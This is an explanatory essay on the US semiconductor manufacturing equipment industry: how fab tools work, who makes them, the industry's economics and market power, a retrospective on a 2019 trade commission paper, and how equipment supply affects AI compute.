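# The US semiconductor equipment industry and the supply of AI compute

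## How chips are made and what the machines do

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment is the machinery that makes, inspects, tests and packages computer chips. A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds electronic switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. A modern chip can hold billions of transistors. People in the industry call the machines tools and a chip factory a fab. The first chip companies built their own machines. *The Health and Competitiveness of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industry* (VerWey, 2019) traces the separate equipment industry to the 1960s, when chip companies began to want outside suppliers with reliable machines at steady prices. The equipment industry started in the United States, and Japan and Europe later became leading suppliers too. The world market came to $136.2 billion in 2025, according to *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment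 Suppliers in 2025*, a ranking by the market research firm TechInsights.

### The cycle on the wafer

Chips are made on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. A furnace grows a cylinder of silicon, saws cut it into wafers, and other machines polish them extremely smooth. The fab then builds many chips at once on each wafer, in dozens of layers. It forms transistors in the silicon itself, then adds metal wiring in insulating layers above. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) describes making a layer as a loop that the fab repeats until the chip is complete. Most of the tools in a fab are used in that loop.

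The first step is deposition, in which a tool coats the wafer with a thin film. The film may be a conductor, an insulator or a semiconductor. The most common method is chemical vapour deposition, in which a vapour leaves a film on the wafer. Physical vapour deposition turns a solid or liquid, often a metal, into vapour and lets it condense on the surface. Lam Research, an American maker of deposition tools, compares this to spray painting, because it is hard to control exactly where the material lands. In plating, the wafer sits in a liquid full of metal ions, and an electric charge pulls them onto it to form the chip's copper wiring. Lam compares this to dipping an object in a can of paint. Atomic layer deposition can deposit films one atom thick, and Khan and colleagues consider it essential for the most advanced chips.

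The next step, lithography, prints the pattern. A machine called a track spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, over the spinning wafer and bakes it. The wafer then moves to a scanner, which uses ultraviolet light to project a reduced image of a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit design, onto the resist. The light chemically changes the resist it hits. In the more common type of resist, the exposed areas dissolve when the track develops the wafer, leaving a stencil.

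The wavelength of the light strongly affects how fine the stencil can be. According to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li 2023), written for the Dutch scanner maker ASML, deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners work mainly at 248 and 193 nanometres and use lenses, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners work at 13.5 nanometres, which requires mirrors. A fab can also make finer features with DUV light by patterning the same layer two or four times, with extra deposition and etching in between. EUV avoids many of those extra steps. Khan and colleagues judged EUV necessary for mass production of what the industry calls 5-nanometre chips.

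Etching cuts the stencil's pattern into the film below. Dry etching uses gases and can cut much more in one direction than in others, so it suits small, steep-sided shapes. Wet etching uses liquid chemicals. It is cheaper and less likely to damage the wafer, but it usually cuts sideways as well as down, and fabs mostly use it for cleaning. Cleaning and stripping tools remove leftover resist and debris. On some passes, instead of etching, the fab uses an ion implanter to fire charged atoms into the exposed areas of the silicon. This changes how well those areas conduct electricity, which is part of what makes a transistor work. Other tools heat the wafer, some for only milliseconds, to alter its properties.

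These steps leave the surface uneven, so a polishing tool flattens it before the next layer, a process called chemical mechanical planarization. A wafer goes through it dozens of times, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Fabs use process-control tools throughout production to measure film thickness and feature width, look for defects on the wafer and check the photomasks. These tools do not change the chip itself. Fabs buy them to raise yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If an engineer catches a fault at the tenth layer, the fab has wasted at most ten layers of work, rather than all the layers it would waste if the fault went unnoticed until the final test.

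Estimates of the number of steps vary widely, probably because the sources divide up the work differently. VerWey counts more than 300 fabrication steps on more than 50 types of equipment. Khan and colleagues give more than 1,000 steps for the production of a chip, and Li gives thousands, over a period that can exceed three months from design to production. Whatever the count, a fab needs the full set of equipment, because even the best scanner is of little use if the fab cannot etch the patterns it prints.

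### Testing and packaging

The work on the wafer is the front end of chipmaking. In the back end, a tester first touches probes to each chip on the wafer to check whether it works. A diamond saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. Other machines attach each working die to a small board called a substrate, connect the two electrically (traditionally with thin wires), and seal the die in a protective case. Many chips also get a metal lid that spreads heat. The finished part then goes through another round of tests.

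Most equipment spending goes to the front end. VerWey cites an estimate of 85 percent, which dates from before the AI boom. Front-end machines are called wafer fab equipment, and many industry statistics list them separately.

### Who makes chips, and which kinds

Many chip companies, including Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom, are "fabless", meaning they design and sell chips but hire other companies to make them. These manufacturers are called foundries, and the largest is TSMC of Taiwan. Intel, Samsung and Micron are integrated device manufacturers, an older type of company that designs chips and makes them in its own fabs. Samsung also runs a foundry for outside customers. Separate firms such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States specialise in packaging and testing. VerWey attributes the split to the rising cost of research and fabs, which led some companies to do only one part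 of the job.

Equipment makers sell to the companies that own the factories. Nvidia's success therefore leads to scanner orders only indirectly, when TSMC expands and buys more scanners.

Chips divide into logic and memory. Logic chips do the calculating, and include a laptop's central processor and the graphics processors, or GPUs, that run AI models. Memory chips hold data. DRAM is the fast working memory a processor draws on, while NAND flash is slower but keeps its contents with the power off. Logic and memory chips go through the same loop of steps, but they need the tools in different proportions. Logic makers put great effort into printing smaller features. NAND makers have stacked more layers, and in 2023 Li reported designs with as many as 175. A taller stack means more films to deposit and deeper holes to etch.

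Chips are also grouped by the age of the process used to make them. Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node and named in nanometres, though the number long ago stopped matching the size of any particular feature. The newest nodes in production are called the leading edge, but where it begins is a matter of convention. Applied Materials draws the line at 7 nanometres in its *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025, the annual report that American law requires. This is a broad definition, given that Khan and colleagues were already writing about TSMC's 5-nanometre node in January 2021. Older nodes remain a large business and supply chips for cars, sensors, power control and communications, most of which don't need the smallest transistors.

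### The main equipment makers

Five companies lead the equipment market, and three of them are American. TechInsights puts ASML first in 2025, with $27.5 billion in revenue, about a fifth of the total. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA follow.

| Firm | Home country | Chiefly sells | Also sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography scanners, including all EUV scanners | Some measurement and inspection tools |
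| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition tools of most kinds | Polishing, ion implantation, etching, inspection and packaging tools |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching and deposition tools | Resist-stripping and cleaning tools |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Tracks, etching and deposition tools | Furnaces, cleaning tools and wafer probers |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement tools | Some deposition and etching tools |

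Applied Materials advertises the widest product range in the industry. Khan and colleagues list it among the leading suppliers of most kinds of deposition tool and of tools for ion implantation, etching, polishing and inspection, but not of scanners, tracks or testers. Lam has a narrower range. Lam Research (2026) names deposition and etch as the main markets for its new leading-edge equipment, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Lam Research*, a trade-press profile, adds stripping and cleaning. KLA's range is narrower still, with process control accounting for 90 percent of revenue according to its *2025 Letter to Stockholders* (2025). The entries for Tokyo Electron rest on Khan and colleagues' data from 2019, so its product mix may have changed since then.

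These product ranges overlap a lot in deposition and etching, where a fab can often choose among three or more of the big suppliers, but they hardly overlap in lithography.

### Inside an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known examples. Each accelerator package contains several chips. One or more processor dies do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data, and a base with very fine wiring connects everything. The parts can come from different companies. For example, Nvidia designs the processor, TSMC makes it and packages it using a method called CoWoS, and SK Hynix of South Korea supplies memory. The blogger manishklach describes both the packaging and the memory as scarce.

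The processor die needs the most advanced wafer tools. A leading-edge foundry prints its finest layers with EUV scanners and others with DUV scanners. Making the transistors requires depositing and etching material almost atom by atom. In the newest designs, current flows through thin ribbons of silicon called nanosheets, and Applied Materials sells an atomic layer deposition tool that wraps these ribbons in metal on every side. Khan and colleagues describe the equivalent etching technique, atomic layer etch, as important for the smallest features of chips at nodes below 10 nanometres. Inspection also matters more for the processor die, because a large die is more likely to contain a fatal defect and fewer large dies fit on each wafer.

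High-bandwidth memory (HBM) begins as DRAM, which goes through the usual loop on its own wafers. The memory maker then stacks the dies and links them with copper columns that run vertically through the silicon. An etching tool cuts deep, narrow holes for the columns, a plating tool fills them with copper, and a bonding machine joins the dies accurately enough for the columns to meet. Lam sells the etching and plating tools. StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language digest of Lam's mid-2026 call with investors, reports 70 percent annual growth in Lam's advanced packaging business, which includes both tools, and lists HBM among the causes. That figure is second-hand, but it fits with KLA attributing its own record sales in fiscal 2025 mainly to investment in advanced logic and HBM.

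The last step puts processor and memory together, and it has come to resemble fab work. CSET describes most advanced packaging tools as fabrication tools adapted to this stage, and its category covers lithography, deposition, etching, cleaning and polishing. The category excludes bonding machines, which CSET counts elsewhere even when they do advanced work, so different firms' figures for "packaging equipment" may not cover the same machines. The assembled parts are hard to measure because they are thick and tend to warp. Applied Materials now sells an electron-beam tool that can pick out details smaller than 10 nanometres on such surfaces. Packages are also getting larger, and in 2026 Applied agreed to buy NEXX, which makes deposition tools for large packaging panels, in anticipation of bigger accelerators. Ordinary testers are still needed at the end because one bad die can spoil a package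 full of good ones.

### From equipment to compute

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI models. People use the word both for a rate, in operations per second, and for a total, the number of operations that go into a job such as training a model. The two are easy to connect. If a developer runs *N* accelerators, each capable of *r* operations per second, for *T* seconds at a fraction *u* of their full speed, the total is

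$$C = N \times r \times u \times T$$

The Apple A16, a phone chip from 2022, performs 17 trillion operations per second, according to Li. Running at full speed for a day, it would perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Frontier AI needs vastly more, so both *N* and *r* have to be large. More tools let fabs make more accelerators, and better tools let them make faster ones, so equipment affects both *N* and *r*.

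Accelerators also have to be installed in working data centres before they can provide compute. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, lists networking equipment, cooling and backup power alongside processors and memory.

The chain runs from equipment to fab capacity to chips to compute. Fab capacity is the number of wafers a fab can process in a month. The number of working chips is the number of wafers multiplied by the dies per wafer and the yield. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large processor dies. At a yield of 50 percent, 1,000 wafers give 30,000 working processors. Raising the yield to 80 percent gives 48,000 with no additional scanners. But each processor also needs memory and packaging. If there is enough of those for only 35,000 processors, the higher yield adds 5,000 accelerators and leaves 13,000 processors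 in storage.

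## The economics of the equipment business

A small group of firms sells most of the world's chipmaking equipment, and its share has grown. VerWey puts the ten largest makers at 69 percent of sales in 2018, up from 58 percent in 2004. The top five in TechInsights' ranking stayed the same from 2024 to 2025. But market shares within the group can change a lot. In 2004 ASML had 40 percent of the lithography market, and Canon and Nikon of Japan had 30 percent each. By 2018 ASML had roughly 75 percent. Established firms therefore seem better protected from newcomers than from each other.

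### Why newcomers struggle

An equipment maker pays for research long before it sells the resulting tool, and the research costs about the same whether it sells ten tools or a thousand. KLA spent $1.53 billion on research in the year to June 2026, or 11.3 percent of revenue, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). Lam Research spent $2.10 billion in the year to June 2025, or 11.4 percent of revenue. That was 40 percent more than four years earlier, according to the accounts in *LAM RESEARCH CORP* on edgar.tools, a site that republishes company filings. Equipment makers often argue that sales to China help pay for such research.

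Both percentages fall within the 10 to 15 percent range that VerWey found in the big American firms' 2018 filings. But for a small company, the dollar amount matters more than the percentage. A firm with a twentieth of KLA's revenue would have to spend more than twice its own revenue to match KLA's research spending.

A newcomer doesn't have to match all of it, because most equipment makers compete in only some parts of the market. Two measurement specialists, Nova of Israel and Nanometrics of the United States, each had about 0.3 percent of world equipment sales in 2018. A small firm can survive in a niche like that, but it is much harder to grow from there into a supplier of tools for many manufacturing steps.

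Equipment makers also learn a great deal from tools already running in customers' fabs, and research spending alone can't replace that experience. Suppose a fault spoils one wafer in 100,000. A newcomer with a single test machine, running 200 wafers a day, would see the fault about once every 500 days. An established maker with 500 machines in production, each running 1,000 wafers a day, would see it about five times a day. Its engineers can find the cause and fix it in the next version, while the newcomer may not know the problem exists. The advantage grows over time because a more reliable tool wins more orders, which yield more data.

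Next, the fab has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it works for a particular process step. Engineers first check that the machine meets its specification. They then run test wafers through the step, measure them, and carry them through the rest of the line, because a flaw in an early layer may appear only when the finished chip fails an electrical test. Each full trial is slow because a wafer can spend weeks or months in the fab. A tool qualified to deposit one insulating film still has to be qualified for the next film, and again at the next customer.

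An established supplier can record revenue from repeat orders more easily than a newcomer can. KLA's *Annual report* for fiscal 2026 lists the customer's acceptance of a tool among the signs that KLA can count a sale as revenue. If the customer has already accepted the same tool to the same specification, KLA can treat acceptance as a formality, provided it can show that the new machine meets the criteria and needs only routine installation. Acceptance is a narrower test than qualification, but a newcomer lacks the track record for either. At the end of June 2026, KLA had deferred about $933 million of system revenue under these rules, equal to only about a month of product sales, whereas a new firm with one unproven tool could have to defer revenue from all of its sales.

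Once production has begun, a fab has a strong reason to keep the tools it already uses. Suppose one tool handles 10,000 wafers a month, each worth $10,000 when finished, for a monthly output of $100 million. A rival offers an equivalent machine for $8 million instead of $10 million. If the fab loses 3 percent of its good chips for one month while engineers adjust the process, it gives up $3 million, more than the $2 million it saved on the machine, before counting the cost of trials. A discount is therefore unlikely to persuade a fab to switch tools on a running line, and a newcomer usually needs a tool that does something the old one can't.

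Switching suppliers is easier while a chipmaker is still developing a new node, since there is no production to disturb. Suppliers compete hard to get their tools into the process at that point, because the winner can expect repeat orders for as long as the chipmaker expands that node. This helps explain why Applied Materials has built the EPIC Center, a research centre in Silicon Valley where chipmakers' engineers work alongside its own. In its *2025 annual report*, written before the centre opened, Applied Materials predicts that this could cut the time from concept to commercial use by up to 30 percent. Chipmakers seem interested. In the Korean news report *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*, 권 (2026) counts 15 partnerships, including new ones with Intel and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia.

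### Income from tools already sold

A sale usually leads to years of further income. Most of KLA's tools come with a 12-month warranty, and afterwards customers buy maintenance contracts, spare parts and training. The tools already working in customers' fabs are called the installed base. KLA's service revenue was $3.13 billion in the year to June 2026, 23 percent of its total revenue.

Applied's service segment had revenue of $6.4 billion in fiscal 2025, or 22.5 percent of the company's total (Applied Materials, 2025). That slightly overstates the share from services, because the segment also sold some new tools for older, 200-millimetre wafers at the time. More than two-thirds of Applied's revenue from recurring services and parts comes from subscriptions, so much of it doesn't depend on equipment breaking down.

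Service is a barrier to entry as well as a source of income. Losing a critical machine for a week can cost a fab far more than the repair, so chipmakers want engineers and parts nearby. Applied Materials can spread the cost of a local team over many machines, while a newcomer may have to pay for a similar team to service only a few. Holding inventory also ties up money. KLA had $3.65 billion of inventory in June 2026, including spare parts and unfinished machines, equal to about eight months of its production and service costs.

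Service orders also cover a longer period than system orders. At the end of fiscal 2025, Applied Materials had $7.1 billion of unfilled system orders and almost exactly the same amount of service orders. At that year's rate of sales, the service orders would last more than 13 months and the system orders about four. Customers can also delay system orders or cancel them before shipment, though they may have to pay a penalty.

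### Why sales swing more than chip output

Chip output depends on how many tools chipmakers have, while equipment sales depend on how many tools they add or replace. This makes equipment sales much more sensitive than chip output to changes in the growth of chip demand. Economists call this the accelerator effect.

Take a fab owner with 1,000 tools who replaces 50 of them each year. To raise capacity by 10 percent, the owner buys 100 extra tools plus the 50 replacements, or 150 in all. To raise capacity by 5 percent, the owner buys 50 extra tools plus 50 replacements, or 100. Equipment orders are a third lower in the second case, even though chip output still rises. With no growth at all, orders would fall to 50. In general, if the owner starts with *K* tools, replaces a share *d* of them and wants capacity to grow by a share *g*, the number of tools bought is

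$$B = K(g + d)$$

The example compares two possible years that start with the same number of tools. If the slow year instead follows the fast one, the owner starts it with 1,100 tools and buys 55 for growth and 55 as replacements, assuming the same replacement rate. Orders then fall 27 percent, from 150 to 110.

Service income makes the fall in the supplier's total income less steep, because it depends on *K* and hardly at all on *g*. If the owner pays 5 percent of a tool's price each year to service every tool in place at the start of the year, the supplier's income in the fast year equals the price of 200 tools, with 150 from sales and 50 from service. The next year it equals the price of 165 tools, with 110 from sales and 55 from service, so total income falls by 17.5 percent.

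The chip industry had a downturn in 2023 and 2024. Lam's revenue fell from $17.4 billion in the year to June 2023 to $14.9 billion in the following year, a drop of 14 percent. KLA's fell by 6.5 percent over the same period, according to the company accounts in edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting and Geographic Information*. KLA's service revenue grew by 10 percent, while its other revenue fell by about 11 percent. This is the pattern in the example, though the swing is smaller. At the example's replacement rate, a slowdown in capacity growth from 10 percent one year to about 7 percent the next would be enough to cut orders by 11 percent.

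Applied fits the pattern less well. edgar.tools' *APPLIED MATERIALS INC /DE* shows that its revenue rose in every year from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2025, including by 2.5 percent in fiscal 2024. Its fiscal year ends in October, which makes the comparison slightly inexact, but the main reason is probably that its customers didn't all slow down together. Applied sells tools for many steps to many kinds of chipmaker, while several of Lam's biggest customers in 2018 were memory makers, whose spending is especially volatile. The one-owner example therefore exaggerates the swing for a supplier with a broad mix of customers.

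These accounts also don't show whether chip output kept rising, because they don't include the number of wafers customers made. KLA's service growth suggests that the installed base was still expanding, but higher service prices could account for some of that growth.

The same arithmetic applies in a boom. In the quarter to October 2026, Applied's system sales were 64 percent higher than a year earlier and its service sales 26 percent higher, based on figures in *Applied Materials posts impressive 53% jump in revenue as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). If the increase in system sales came entirely from extra tools at constant prices, then at the example's replacement rate, capacity growth would have to rise from 5 percent one year to between 10 and 11 percent the next. Some of the increase probably reflects more expensive machines.

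Suppliers have to keep funding research through downturns, because one that skips a generation of tools may miss the whole node. Lam raised its research spending by 10 percent in the year its revenue fell, so research rose from 9.9 to 12.8 percent of revenue. A newcomer without an installed base would have to fund research through a downturn from savings or investors' money.

### Large buyers and large sellers

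The industry also has few buyers. In their 2018 filings, the three largest American equipment makers each named at least one customer that accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue. KLA named only Samsung, according to VerWey. Applied named Samsung, TSMC and Intel. Lam named Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK Hynix and Toshiba, so these five buyers together provided more than half of its sales.

KLA's more recent filings show similar customer concentration. One customer accounted for about 19 percent of revenue in fiscal 2025 and one for about 13 percent in fiscal 2024, while two accounted for 18 and 15 percent in fiscal 2023. The number of customers above 10 percent is a crude measure, because a buyer that slips from 11 percent to 9 percent drops out of the count but is still a very large customer. In its fiscal 2026 report, KLA attributes the concentration to mergers and closures among chipmakers.

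Large chipmakers can use their size to bargain with equipment makers. KLA gives some customers credits for buying in volume, and a large chipmaker can postpone an order for months if demand looks weak. It can also split its orders when several suppliers have suitable tools, as they often do in deposition and etching, but it can't do this for EUV scanners. Whether the chipmaker or the equipment maker has more bargaining power depends on the tool, on whether the fab has already qualified a second supplier, and on how badly the chipmaker wants to expand.

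Even when an equipment supplier has no close rival, it and its largest customers depend on each other. A customer that provided 19 percent of KLA's revenue in fiscal 2025 spent about $2.3 billion. If that customer stopped buying, KLA's revenue would fall sharply, but the customer would have to open new production lines without inspection tools that its engineers know and trust. This probably keeps prices from becoming very high or very low. Bargaining power also shifts over the industry cycle, since a chipmaker rushing to add capacity for AI has less time to negotiate than one with idle machines.

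Equipment makers are in a stronger position than most of their suppliers. Ichor and Ultra Clean, which make subsystems for chipmaking tools, get most of their revenue from one or two customers. Castellano (2026), in *Why Semiconductor Equipment Suppliers Are Crushing Their Customers in 2026*, argues that Applied and Lam capture more of the value because they design the complete system and deal directly with the fabs. The piece is investment commentary, mainly about which shares to buy, but the dependence it describes is real. Applied is also vulnerable, because it gets certain key parts from a single qualified supplier.

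### Why tools get dearer

New tools tend to cost more with each node because smaller features leave less room for error, so the machines need finer control and take more research to develop. A single machine could cost $120 million by 2019, according to VerWey.

Equipment makers have to recover their research spending from fewer customers, because fewer companies can afford to make chips at each new node. If a tool costs $1 billion to develop and the maker expects to sell 500, each sale has to recover $2 million of that cost. If the next version costs $1.5 billion to develop and only 300 sell, each sale has to recover $5 million.

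Chipmakers will pay more for a machine that raises output or yield enough to justify the price. A machine that costs twice as much but processes twice as many wafers costs the same per wafer, and one that raises the yield of expensive processor dies may pay for itself within months. Rising prices alone are therefore weak evidence of market power. To be stronger evidence, prices would have to rise faster than the machine's value to the fab, or faster than the cost of developing and making it, and public accounts rarely contain enough detail to check either.

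### What the margins show about market power

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making and servicing the products. Operating margin is the share left after also subtracting research, selling and administrative costs. KLA's margins in the table are calculated from the cost lines in its results. Lam Research's adjusted quarterly figures leave out some items, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

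| Firm | Period | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Year to October 2026 | 50.0% | 32.2% |
| KLA | Year to June 2026 | 61.3% | 41.7% |
| Lam Research | Quarter to June 2026 | 52.0% | 38.4% |

Henry Fund (2026), a report by a University of Iowa investment fund, attributes KLA's high gross margin to stable pricing power and the lack of a credible competitor of similar size. It puts the margin at about 64 percent, with a range of only 63.8 to 65.2 percent over six years. This figure is higher than the one in the table, probably because it covers process control alone.

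The narrow range of KLA's gross margin over the six years is better evidence of pricing power than its high level. The level is high partly because inspection tools contain a lot of software and design work, which companies count as research and leave out of gross margin. The six years include a downturn in which KLA's equipment sales fell by a tenth, when a supplier facing strong rivals would have been under pressure to cut prices. Lam's gross margin rose from 44.6 percent to 47.3 percent in the year its revenue fell, though a change in which tools it sold could explain some of the increase.

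Operating margin avoids the accounting problem. KLA's is about 42% of revenue, after paying for all its research. In fiscal 2026 the company returned $3.35 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, more than twice what it spent on research. Profits this high would normally attract competitors, but few have appeared at scale, which suggests that the barriers to entry are real.

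Applied's gross profit exceeds its operating profit by about $6.1 billion, which covers research, selling, administration and any other operating charges. A high ratio of research spending to sales mainly shows how much a company must spend to stay in the business, and is weak evidence of market power by itself. Chip companies spent an even larger share of their sales on research in 2017, 18.7 percent on average, and many of them faced tough competition.

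The share of revenue from service depends partly on equipment sales, so it is a poor measure of how locked in customers are. At KLA it rose from 20 percent in fiscal 2023 to 24 percent in fiscal 2024 and then fell to 22 percent, mostly because equipment sales dropped and then recovered. At Applied it fell from about 22 percent to 18 percent between the October quarters of 2025 and 2026, even though service revenue was growing fast. Better evidence of lock-in would be a comparison of what original makers and independent repair firms charge for service, along with how often customers choose the independents.

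All of these margins were also earned during a boom, when a supplier can spread its fixed costs over more sales. Between the March and June quarters of 2026, Lam's revenue grew by about 15 percent and its operating expenses by only 6 percent. Its gross margin rose from 49.9 to 52.0 percent and its operating margin from 35.0 to 38.4 percent. Lam's bargaining power over its customers is very unlikely to have changed enough in three months to explain these increases.

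## How healthy the industry is, and how to tell

People who call the American equipment industry healthy may be referring to its finances, its competitiveness or its technological leadership. Financial health covers sales, profit and orders. Competitiveness is the ability to win sales against rivals, usually measured by market share. Technological leadership is the ability to make tools that nobody else can make. The three often go together, because a firm with a unique tool tends to win orders and earn a high margin on them, but an industry can be strong in one and weak in another.

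### When the measures disagree

Applied Materials had record revenue of $28.37 billion in fiscal 2025, up 4 percent, but its market share fell. Sales of front-end equipment grew by about 12 percent that year, according to SEMI (2026), the chip industry's main association for suppliers. *Applied Materials Faces Market Share Test as Global Chip Equipment Spending Surges* (Castellano, 2026) puts Applied's share of wafer fab equipment sales at 20.0 percent in 2024 and 17.9 percent in 2025. Over the same period, Lam's share rose from 9.1 to 11.2 percent, KLA's from 7.9 to 8.2 percent, and ASML's from 22.4 to 23.0 percent.

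Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told investors on a call in November 2025 that the company was holding its share where it could compete (transcript from MarketBeat, 2025). He attributed the fall in its overall share to changes in trade rules, which had shrunk the part of the Chinese market open to Applied, and to spending elsewhere, which had grown fastest on things Applied sold little of or didn't sell at all. Advanced chipmakers, for example, had put more of their money into lithography. By this account, Applied's share fell without the losses to rivals that a falling share usually suggests.

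A firm's overall market share can fall even if it holds its share of the segment it serves. Suppose a market has two segments of $50 billion each, and a firm has 40 percent of one and none of the other, so its overall share is 20 percent. If the segment it doesn't serve grows to $62 billion while its own segment stays flat and it keeps its 40 percent there, its overall share falls to 17.9 percent.

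I chose those numbers to match Applied's, so they show only that Dickerson could be right.

ASML's gain fits the explanation, since Applied doesn't sell scanners. Lam's gain fits less well, because Lam competes directly with Applied in deposition and etching. But Lam also sells heavily to NAND makers, a market in which Applied has historically been weaker, so it may not have gained at Applied's expense. Settling the question would require market shares for each type of tool and customer.

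The shift made almost no difference to the American industry as a whole. By Castellano's figures, the combined share of Applied, Lam and KLA went from 37.0 to 37.3 percent.

A firm can also win most of a market without having anything unique. VerWey puts Lam's share of the 2018 market for etching tools at roughly 60 percent. Yet Lam told the US Commerce Department in January 2019 that "there is current foreign availability for all of our technologies". Lam was arguing against export controls, so it had a reason to play down its lead. But Tokyo Electron and Applied also sold etching tools, and Lam's strong position probably owed a lot to its reliability, its service and the fact that fabs had already qualified its tools.

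Fast growth doesn't prove leadership either. According to Castellano, Chinese equipment makers' revenue grew by an average of 36 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 percent for Lam, KLA and ASML. But no Chinese firm sells an EUV scanner. A company's sales can also fall without it becoming less competitive. KLA's revenue fell in the last downturn, but its gross margin held steady, so there is little sign that rivals were taking its business.

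### The 2019 trade commission paper

VerWey's paper is a useful benchmark because VerWey tried to judge the whole American industry before the AI boom, relying mainly on trade statistics, market shares and company filings. VerWey worked for the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that studies trade, but the views in the paper are VerWey's own.

The trade figures look strong. American equipment exports rose from $14.5 billion in 2014 to $22.3 billion in 2018, while imports rose only from $13.2 billion to $15.2 billion, so the surplus grew from $1.4 billion to $7.1 billion. VerWey gives the growth in exports as 35 percent, but on these figures it was 54 percent. The lower number seems to come from dividing the increase by the 2018 total instead of the 2014 total.

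The import figures are less reliable because they include a customs category, added in 2016, for machines that don't fit anywhere else in the tariff schedule's machinery chapter. Imports in that category grew from $1.38 billion in 2016 to $3.5 billion in 2018. Some of those machines may have been unrelated to chips, so the real surplus in chip equipment could have been larger.

Trade figures also measure what companies make in the United States, not how well American companies do. If an American firm builds a tool in Asia and sells it to a Korean fab, the sale adds to the firm's revenue but not to American exports. Singapore had about 10 percent of world equipment exports from 2014 to 2018, although no leading equipment maker is headquartered there. The United States had 23 percent, while VerWey puts American firms' share of the world market at around 50 percent. Sales to American fabs can't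 explain much of that gap, because the three largest firms earned over 90 percent of their equipment revenue abroad.

The 50 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's table of 2018 market shares, in which the American firms' shares add up to about 37 percent. For the total to reach 50 percent, smaller American firms would have needed more than 40 percent of the sales that the table doesn't assign to a named company. That is possible but seems high.

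Employment figures also depend on whether they count jobs in the United States or jobs at American firms. The industry employed roughly 15,500 people in the United States in 2016, whereas five large American firms employed about 58,600 in 2018, including staff abroad and staff who didn't work on chip equipment. A policymaker who cares about factory jobs at home would look at the smaller number, but neither number helps much in judging whether American firms can outcompete Tokyo Electron.

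A trade surplus can shrink for good reasons. If chipmakers build more fabs in the United States, they will import more Dutch scanners and Japanese tracks, and may buy American tools that would otherwise have been exported. The surplus would then fall even if American equipment makers lost no orders.

VerWey names five trends likely to affect the industry:

- China's growth as both a producer and a buyer of chips
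- demand from AI
- the approaching limits of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years at the same or a lower price
- the introduction of EUV lithography
- tighter rules on foreign investment and exports

The paper treats each trend as both a challenge and an opportunity. China, for example, had at least 30 new fabs or production lines planned, all of which would need equipment, but its government wanted the country to make that equipment itself.

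### How the expectations turned out

VerWey cites a growth forecast by the market research firm IBIS that turned out to be too low. It predicted that the American industry would grow by 1.7 percent a year from 2018 to 2023, after growing by 14.7 percent a year over the previous five years. World equipment sales rose from below $60 billion in 2017, according to a chart in the same paper, to $117.1 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, or at least 10 percent a year. American firms seem to have kept pace, since Applied, Lam and KLA together had about 36 percent of the market in 2018 and 37 percent in 2024, though the two sources define the market somewhat differently.

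IBIS was forecasting business in the United States, not American firms' worldwide sales, so a strict test would need IBIS's own figure for 2023. The forecast could have been right if nearly all the firms' growth was abroad, but it was far too low as a guide to how the firms would do.

The AI forecast was too low as well. The consulting firm McKinsey, which VerWey cites, expected the AI chip market to grow from $17 billion in 2017 to $65 billion by 2025. Nvidia reported about $115 billion of data-centre revenue in the year to January 2025. That figure includes networking equipment and complete systems, but they can't explain so large a gap.

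The paper correctly predicted that AI would increase demand for equipment. Its main example was cars, which were gaining sensors and self-driving functions, but the boom came from data centres. Equipment spending in Europe fell 41 percent in 2025, which SEMI attributes to continued weak automotive and industrial demand.

The prediction about EUV is harder to judge. VerWey expected chipmakers to use deposition, etching and measurement tools "less intensively" as they moved from DUV to EUV. The reasoning was partly right, since EUV does avoid many of the extra steps that DUV needs. The source was a 2018 article by Castellano, whose title predicted changes at the top of the equipment ranking. The ranking did change, with ASML fourth in VerWey's table for 2018 and first in TechInsights' ranking for 2025.

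But chipmakers haven't needed less etching and deposition equipment overall, and Lam's sales have grown. Its revenue in the September 2026 quarter was more than half its revenue for the whole year to June 2024. Taller NAND stacks, nanosheet transistors and HBM all require extra deposition and etching, which can outweigh the steps that EUV saves. Dickerson took heavy spending on lithography in 2025 as a sign that orders for other process tools would pick up in 2026, and they did.

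The paper's view of Moore's Law has proved more accurate. VerWey expected slower progress in shrinking transistors to push companies towards new materials, three-dimensional designs and specialised equipment. Applied's advanced packaging business is growing by 90 percent in 2026, according to *Chip Equipment Stocks Just Got a Big 2027 Forecast From Applied Materials* (Ehsan, 2026).

### World sales and forecasts

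World equipment sales rose 15 percent to $135.1 billion in 2025, according to SEMI, but the growth came from Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan's purchases rose 90 percent to $31.5 billion, and South Korea's rose 26 percent to $25.8 billion. Their combined increase of about $20 billion was larger than the worldwide increase of $18 billion, so purchases in the rest of the world fell overall. China was still the largest buyer, at $49.3 billion, almost unchanged from 2024. Purchases in North America fell 20 percent to $10.9 billion, although Applied and KLA both reported record sales that year.

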